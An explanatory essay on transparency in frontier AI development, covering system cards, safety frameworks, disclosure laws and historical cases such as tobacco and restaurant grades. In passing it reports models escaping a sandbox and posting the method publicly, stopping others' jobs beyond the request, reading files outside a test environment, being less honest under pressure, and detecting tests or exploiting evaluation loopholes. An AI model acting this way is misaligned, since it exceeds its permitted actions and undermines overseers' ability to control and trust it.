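# Transparency in frontier AI development: the case for disclosure rules, and how to write and judge them

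## How frontier AI is developed and what companies publish about it

Transparency in frontier AI development means telling people outside an AI company what its most capable models can do, how the company built and tested them, and what dangers it found. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually define it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations try.

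*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed eight companies with noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI also train frontier models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and trail the leading models by some months.

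These companies hold safety information that governments and researchers need. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from that imbalance and proposes ways for developers to report what they know. The size of the imbalance depends on the stage a model has reached.

### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited set of partners on April 7, 2026, is a convenient example because the company described its development in some detail. Most of the account below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

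Developers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, a language model then learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). When the model predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the run takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer's staff know that the model exists, and a company that rents out the chips may know that a large run is under way.

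Staff can also form an early idea of how good the model will be. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described a forecast that it made shortly after the training run began. It trained much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models; c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But nobody can tell from a low loss exactly which skills a model will have, and OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have very strong general capabilities because of early signs during training.

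Post-training turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalizes those it does not. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check on whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers alternate between training and testing, and save "snapshots" of the model along the way. They often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards so testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic also pays workers on outside data platforms to compare answers and to attack its models, so more people may see a model's outputs.

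The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as AI research. Anthropic used to let staff work with a snapshot of a model as soon as results from tests run during training looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour delay, during which only a small testing group had access and the model could not work inside agentic tools such as Claude Code, where it acts on its own. A team drawn from alignment (the effort to make models do what their developers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick checks. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and an early version went into internal use on February 24.

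The check missed the worst behavior. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being told to. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs too. The company wrote that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. So the developer learned important things about its model only by using it, when the only outsiders with access were a few pilot users and testers.

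The public learned of the model by accident on March 26, 30 days into its internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that a draft announcement was in an unsecured, searchable data store among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error, confirmed the model existed and said early-access customers were already trying it. At that point outsiders had seen none of the test results behind the company's opinion of its model.

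Those results came 12 days later, with the system card. By then, Anthropic had given the model to outside testers, including government organizations, to examine it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. It had also decided against general release. Partner organizations that maintain important software got access for cybersecurity work only. This was the first time the company had published a system card for a model it was not releasing generally, so the public had a long description of a model it could not try. Ordinary users first got a model of this class when Anthropic released a successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners.

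Other companies have chosen to speak earlier. On September 1, 2026, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. It had already said that Astra might reach this level. OpenAI chose when to make its announcement, and Anthropic had meant to do the same, since the page data Fortune found for Anthropic's draft already included a publication date.

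### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Most of what an outsider can read about a frontier model comes in one of three documents.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that both contain a section on transparency. The core of such a policy is a set of thresholds. For example, OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also gets that rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target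 given only a stated goal.

Astra was the first model OpenAI gave this rating. It scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. The rating triggered stronger safeguards, even for work inside the company, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it put them in place. The framework evidently affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

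The wording of such a threshold can matter a good deal. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than past ones. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help. It said that it had meant something stricter and would probably revise the text. By September, the threshold depended on whether a model could substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence now holds such projects back. The new wording may well be better, and outsiders could follow the change because Anthropic had published both versions. But a threshold does not constrain a company very much if the company can change it after a model has arguably crossed it. Frameworks also do not determine every major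 decision. Anthropic stated that its policy had not required it to keep Mythos Preview from general release.

A system card is a document, published with a model, that reports the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. California law calls it a transparency report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cyber skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Some of the findings are unfavorable to the company. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester caught it using a security flaw to read files outside its test environment.

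OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar range of topics and adds a short section on how the company guarded the model during internal use. OpenAI amended the card on three dates in the month of its release, once to correct scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, so the launch-day version of a card may not be final. According to the OECD's *Building trust in AI*, an article that presents Anthropic's approach, the company found that cards often fail to convey their main points to non-specialists, and it began to publish a simplified summary of each model. In 2025, companies published some cards late and others not at all.

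A risk report assesses a developer's models as a whole. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly, separately from its launches, to explain how its models' capabilities, the threats it worries about and its safeguards relate to one another. Each new system card states whether the model changes the latest overall assessment. The August 2026 report described the situation as of July 15. That report and the September system card both rated the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model as "low". The company had earlier rated it "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's policy extends the reports to models in internal use only when the company determines that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's judgment about which unreleased models to mention.

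### How publication narrowed

The 2026 cards contain very little about how the companies made their models. Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. OpenAI devotes one sentence to Astra's data, stating that it was diverse and that the company filtered it.

Papers used to disclose much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, stated the model's size (175 billion parameters, another word for weights) and listed the datasets with each one's share of the training mix. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of chips used. Other researchers could use such figures to work out what an advance cost and what it depended on.

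The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 broke with this. OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Even the chart of its successful forecast showed compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers could see how well the curve fitted but not how much compute OpenAI had used.

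Both reasons have some force. A rival could save money by copying a recipe, and so could someone who intends harm. But OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, so readers cannot tell which details it considered dangerous and which only valuable to rivals. The company did plan to show further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

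The same document included an extensive system card on GPT-4's risks and reported the model's results on dozens of exams. Leading companies have since continued to publish a great deal about how their models behave and almost nothing about what went into them, though there are exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some developers as highly transparent about their methods and accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. It nonetheless finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are built, tested and protected, and least about those used only inside the companies.

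### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, four months after the GPT-4 report, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public, describing its capabilities, limitations and the safety tests they had run. This promise applied to models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies signed up that September.

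The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detailed information that could not be made public with trusted parties, including their home governments.

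Companies still refer to these promises. Anthropic, for example, cites the Seoul commitments when describing its safety practices, along with a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in their Hiroshima process. But comparing companies on this basis is difficult because companies are asked for similar information at different levels of detail in the Seoul and G7 texts, according to the OECD article.

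The 2023 and 2024 promises were voluntary, though California and the European Union have since written some duties to publish into law. The White House reporting promise took effect when a model reached the public, and under the Seoul text, companies were to publish their policies. Neither promise obliged a developer to announce a model that it was using only in-house, so Anthropic could use Mythos Preview for six weeks before publishing anything about it without breaking either one.

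## The argument that society cannot see advanced AI coming

Most companies develop their products in private, and few people object. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo argued that frontier AI should be an exception in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a short essay for TIME. Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a think tank. Kokotajlo was running the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He had left OpenAI six months earlier, after about two years of forecasting and policy research there, because he no longer expected the company to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability.

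Kokotajlo had supported California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), and Ball had criticized it. TIME reported in August 2024 that the bill would require companies training large-scale models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September, about two weeks before the essay appeared.

### The premises

Their argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

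1. Forecasts for AI differ enormously. Some forecasters expect it to change the next decade about as much as word processing did, and others compare it to smartphones or the internet. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ball and Kokotajlo describe as a new species, smarter and more capable than human beings.
2. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about the frontier. The essay names OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, and says that they rarely publish their most advanced research.
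3. The public cannot deliberate about something it does not know exists. The companies have themselves said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation.
4. Ignorance can lead to a harmful law as easily as to no law at all.
5. A company could build a system of world-changing power almost entirely in secret. Perhaps only its own staff and a few people at the top of the US government would know, and such an imbalance of power is at odds with republican government.
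6. Disclosure has fewer downsides than other kinds of regulation, and more people are likely to support it.

Ball and Kokotajlo concluded that transparency is "the key to making AI go well". They proposed that developers announce major new capabilities and publish both their safety cases and the goals they train models to follow. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers.

The argument combines two complaints, one about policy and one about power, and it is possible to accept either without the other. The first is that voters and legislators are making decisions without the facts, which could be true even of an ordinary technology. The second is that a handful of people might come to control something that no one else can match, and it depends on AI becoming extraordinarily capable.

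Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted disclosure for different reasons, as they explained in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years, and thought that rules often worsen the problem they address. He preferred to let companies largely govern themselves for a while, with private institutions such as independent evaluators as a check, and thought disclosure would improve everyone's incentives in the meantime. Kokotajlo wanted government to take decisions about frontier AI away from the companies. He thought disclosure would prepare the way for stronger regulation by teaching society what was going on.

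Ball has since helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and then returned to think-tank work, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026, to lead a new team on frontier policy and internal governance. In his announcement, Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he said he would keep his independence as a writer, except on confidential company plans and some legal matters. He also wrote that his ideas about how AI companies govern themselves would remain "hopelessly abstract" while he was outside one. His new job is a reason to treat what he says now with more caution. But his reason for taking it supports the premise that the companies hold most of the knowledge, since he had already worked on AI policy in the White House and still felt he could not see enough.

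### What advocates want transparency for

People who ask for transparency want it for at least five purposes.

Disclosure can give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 essay, gives the example of a company that discovers its model can explain new routes to biological weapons. Biosecurity experts and government officials would need to know immediately to build up other defenses. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear of such capabilities closer to when companies notice them. Early warning also helps defend against cyberattacks. A warning released with the product is much less useful to organizations that maintain important software, because they need time to fix flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. This is why Anthropic gave such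 organizations early access to Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can also correct bad tests. OpenAI's testing failed to catch that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree), and Transformer suggests that outside experts might have noticed. An independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biology tests for another model, o1-preview, could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Kokotajlo also wants outside experts involved. He thinks that people in a race to market tend to persuade themselves that the risks are acceptable. When he suggested at OpenAI that a training method might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, some colleagues took the idea very seriously and others dismissed it. He wished that academics could have joined these conversations, which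 took place in the company cafeteria.

The third purpose is accountability. Wildeford complains that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and until then outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's proposal for a disclosure law, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), would make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. Anthropic says publication would let people distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

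Others appeal to democratic choice. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote in *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks* (TIME, December 2025) that choices about AI's future require public buy-in because they could affect everyone. Ball and Kokotajlo say much the same about the goals companies train their models to follow, which they think people have a basic democratic right to know. Unlike the other purposes, this one does not depend on results, because a right to know would hold even if disclosure never prevented an accident.

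Finally, disclosure can supply evidence for later laws. Anthropic says that published frameworks and system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, says that better reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on shared risks. Companies have an obvious interest in putting disclosure before regulation, because this postpones stricter rules. That is a reason to watch how long the delay lasts, but the evidence would still be useful.

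No single rule will serve all five purposes equally well. For example, a confidential call to biosecurity officials gives early warning but does not inform democratic choice. An annual report may help a legislature, but it will reach defenders too late.

### The evidence dilemma

Gathering evidence for later laws is meant to address what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, harm may come first. Bommasani and colleagues quote an earlier edition's warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

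Waiting may not produce clear evidence, either. According to the 2026 edition, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Rules that specify particular tests would also date quickly. Anthropic argues that evaluation methods become outdated within months.

Disclosure rules can partly ease this dilemma. They do not settle which safety measures are right, so they lock in less than a mandatory standard would, and they produce some of the information that legislators are waiting for. Bommasani and colleagues call this "evidence-generating policy". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the transparency law passed in 2025, as an attempt to ease the dilemma in this way.

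Disclosure can quickly change what policymakers know, as it did in the months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He asked a group of scholars for advice, and they released a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. In between, OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The scholars cited both disclosures as evidence that the risk had grown since their draft. Nobody had forced the companies to publish these findings, so policymakers depended on their willingness to do so.

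This does not remove the dilemma. A legislature can choose a poor reporting format and then fail to revise it. And if capabilities jump, the reports may arrive with little time left to use them.

### Is the danger too speculative?

A critic could object that wide forecasts are a weak basis for a legal duty. Experts looking at the same partial evidence reach very different conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control are decades away, while others thought in 2025 that society-wide harm could arise within months. They advise policymakers to ask how much risk AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

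Ball and Kokotajlo start from the premise that nobody knows whether catastrophe is likely, so someone who calls the danger unproven agrees with them on that point. Ball thinks some of the risks are overblown because institutions take a long time to adopt new technology, but he still wants disclosure. Kokotajlo would let the burden on developers grow with the danger. For a model like GPT-4, he would accept a one-paragraph safety case explaining that the model is too weak to do what people fear.

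Because the effects of any new product are uncertain, the premise also needs some reason to take the high forecasts seriously. That reason is stronger now than in 2024. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

### Would disclosure inform anyone?

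Companies already publish long system cards, and anyone can try a public model, but developers have been disclosing less of the most revealing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and to what effect. Ball had the impression in 2024 that the companies were also becoming more compartmentalized internally, partly for security, so even a frontier developer's staff may not know what its best model can do.

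A harder problem is that ordinary readers may misunderstand what is disclosed. If a specialist could not interpret the o1-preview tests, most voters are unlikely to manage it. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model could do a virologist's job, but the same scholars warn that exam-style scores can be a poor guide to what a model does in real use. Raw disclosure can also give false reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model is not shown to be low-risk just because attackers hired to find its weaknesses found none.

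The reply is that democratic deliberation has never required every voter to read the technical documents. Scientists, journalists and officials read them and argue about them in public. Kokotajlo makes this argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) and guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of safety cases. Secrecy does not prevent public confusion either. The leaked announcement of Mythos Preview, for instance, came with no test results. The objection is therefore a good argument against publishing scores alone, but it does not refute the premise about deliberation, provided that disclosures contain enough detail for experts to find mistakes.

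Better information will not necessarily produce better laws, because legislators may ignore it and companies may choose what to reveal with a particular law in mind. But the premise about ignorance is only that people who lack the facts can err in either direction, by banning something useful or by ignoring something dangerous. Others have reached the same view without appealing to AGI. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* asks whether political leaders can make the necessary policies when they know so little about AI. The AI scholar Kate Crawford, in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI*, says it is very hard to regulate something "that you cannot see into".

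### Is disclosure cheap, and is it anything definite?

"Transparency" is easy to support because it can mean many things. One reader commented under the Transformer essay that the call for it was becoming "something of a mantra", and asked for practical mechanisms, such as audits under confidentiality agreements. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complains that companies often claim to support transparency while revealing little, and singles out Microsoft. The word also covers several kinds of information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) distinguishes what goes into a model, how the model itself works, and how it affects users and society. A company could be open about only one of these and still call itself transparent.

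Ball and Kokotajlo can answer this objection because they named four measures. Anthropic has also proposed which developers a law should cover and which documents they should publish. The objection is fair when someone calls for transparency without proposing specific rules. It also matters for the claim that disclosure costs little, because nobody can estimate the cost of a rule until someone has written it.

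One foreseeable cost of disclosure is that announcing a breakthrough might push rivals to race harder. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness partly for this reason. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would learn of an American breakthrough through spying even if the American public did not. The spying argument is more persuasive about China than about a competing American company, which may have no spies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also calls the racing risk minimal, on the ground that disclosure would give regulators and third parties better oversight. Better oversight may be a good reason to accept the risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. The 2024 proposal contains a better safeguard, which is that a company would reveal that it had reached a capability but keep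 the method secret. Rivals would still benefit from learning that the capability is achievable.

The prediction about political support has held up so far. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53 in 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as narrower and "light-touch", with no specific standards for companies' safety plans. The legislature passed it in a bipartisan vote, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office. Unlike SB 1047, it became law. New York passed its own law the same year.

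### Does seeing a risk give anyone power over it?

The main complaint against SB 53 is its lack of standards, which also made it easier to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks and still comply. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Everyone would then see the danger but have no new means of stopping it. Kokotajlo similarly concedes that even under his proposals, the same small group of biased people would make the important decisions, though with input from more people.

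Knowledge does let people use the powers they already have. Software maintainers can fix flaws, customers can go elsewhere, and legislators can write the next law. Kokotajlo's own departure from OpenAI is a small example. He refused to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticizing the company, at the risk of losing shares worth millions of dollars. When the story became public, the reaction was so strong that OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the shares, without a regulator having to intervene. But dropping an embarrassing clause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its best model, and public pressure may not be enough to bring about a delay.

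Some advocates therefore want disclosure together with something stronger. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that Bengio named transparency and liability as the two main tools governments can use to change the AI race. In 2026 Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and some critics now think disclosure is no longer enough. The objection defeats the idea that transparency alone will make AI go well. The premise that secrecy creates an imbalance of power still stands, because people cannot use any of their powers over a system they do not know about.

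### Which premises need AGI to be close?

Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the scenario that worries him, the company's leaders keep the system secret for months and use it to build still more powerful ones, while a few dozen people are responsible for judging whether it can be trusted. Those people may not find out in time if it can't be, and even if it can, a tiny group will have unprecedented power.

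The premise about a secret, world-changing system depends heavily on this forecast. It assumes that such a system is possible and that a company could hide it. Kokotajlo admits that hiding it would be difficult if, for example, the system had to learn from millions of customer interactions. And if AGI is 30 years away, legislators have little reason to act on the scenario this year. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because a model need not be AGI to give its owner unusual power. Anthropic's weeks of unannounced work with Mythos Preview are an example.

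The premises about concentrated knowledge, public deliberation and bad laws do not depend on short timelines. Marcus wants to know what goes into AI systems so that people can understand their biases and their use of copyrighted work, and both are problems with products already on sale. Uncertainty about the future also does not depend on any particular date for AGI. The claim that disclosure costs less than other rules holds on long timelines too, although a legislature with decades to act could also wait and design something better.

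Timelines change which purpose is most urgent. Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Closing that gap would give software maintainers valuable time to fix flaws. It would help a legislature much less, since California took about a year after the veto of SB 1047 to pass SB 53.

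## What disclosure did in earlier technologies

Governments required companies to disclose information long before AI, so there is some evidence on whether such rules work. Bommasani and colleagues, scholars whom Newsom consulted after he vetoed SB 1047, recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which government draws on developers' knowledge of their own models but makes sure outsiders can check developers' claims. They support it with three historical cases in which somebody knew of a risk early and the response came late: the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry.

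### The internet, tobacco and oil

Experts publicly warned about the internet's weaknesses. In 1976 an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and explained why the operating systems of the day were so hard to secure. Networks then served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant only to count the machines on the internet. It compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to single incidents without changing the underlying design, and the flaws were entrenched by the time the internet became a commercial service. Bommasani and colleagues say that these flaws now cost the United States millions of dollars a year, but they also put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be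 hundreds of billions of dollars. The gap between those figures makes it hard to estimate the cost of delay.

Tobacco companies misled the public about the harm of smoking. In the 1950s, researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and the rule overrode tougher efforts by the states. Much of what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits, which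 ended in a 1998 settlement requiring them to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues blame the concealment for prolonging a public health crisis, but do not estimate how many deaths it caused.

Oil companies had evidence of future harm. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and described a 25% increase in its concentration by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63 to 83% accuracy. In 1980 an engineer warned a task force at the institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel and played down the danger. The deception eventually led to lawsuits. On the cost, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British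 government study, which estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of GDP a year and preventing it about 1%. But those figures compare acting with not acting, and nobody knows how much sooner governments would have acted if the companies had been honest.

Secrecy was only part of the trouble in these cases. The internet's weaknesses had been described in a published journal, independent doctors had found the link with cancer, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. The tobacco and oil companies hid that they privately accepted evidence they were attacking in public. A duty to publish their research would have made that harder, and outside checks would have made it harder still. The cases therefore support the "verify" half of the slogan better than they support disclosure alone. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency necessary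 but insufficient. They also say they do not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers.

They praise pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as success stories, and cite a federal estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades. But in 1968 the US government required car makers to fit belts, not just to publish how dangerous their cars were without them. These examples suggest that an industry can prosper under safety standards, but they don't show that disclosure makes products safer. Testing that claim requires a case in which a government changed only what the public could see.

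### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County came close to this in 1998. Its health inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grade on a card in the window, and the rule took effect in January.

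In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the economists Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after the change, using every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and matching 13,544 restaurants to their sales tax records. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average.

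Higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors do not control, and found that they fell by 20%. This was the most important finding because it suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie's study came out. In 61% of the debates they identified, someone cited the fall in illness.

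Ho and colleagues had believed the result too, and found the problem while designing a trial of grades in Seattle. The method behind the estimate compares changes:

effect = (ΔF_LA − ΔF_control) − (ΔD_LA − ΔD_control)

ΔF is the change in the logarithm of hospital admissions for foodborne illness after January 1998. ΔD is the same change for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. The control is a region without the new rule. If admissions fall more in Los Angeles than in the control, and only for foodborne illness, the grades probably caused the difference.

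The calculation is valid only if Los Angeles and the control region, the rest of California, were following the same trend before the change, and they were not. Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, and cases were already falling before restaurants posted grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

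When Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as the control, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% elsewhere, so the estimated effect of grading was about zero. Jin and Leslie's model still gave a large effect on these data, but only because it assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend in the control region, where they actually moved in opposite directions. The model also produced an equally large "effect" of grading in the Southern California counties that had made no change.

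In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to California as a whole, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation, because Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and it would be odd for a rule to do twice as much good in a neighboring county as in the county that adopted it.

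Nobody has overturned the finding on revenue, and other evidence shows that diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which San Francisco's scores appeared on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and by a further 9% when the site showed an explicit warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive another.

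Without the hospital result, the rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret, because inspectors may have become more lenient. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier article by Ho, drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how governments designed and ran their grading systems. New York's inspectors scored so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable. A grade can evidently change where people eat even when it poorly predicts whether they will get sick.

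### Factory emissions and hospital report cards

The Toxics Release Inventory is the standard example from environmental policy. Since 1987, US law has required industrial plants to report their annual releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. The inventory does not require plants to reduce their releases. Reported emissions fell substantially afterwards, and people often credit the inventory with a reduction of about 45%.

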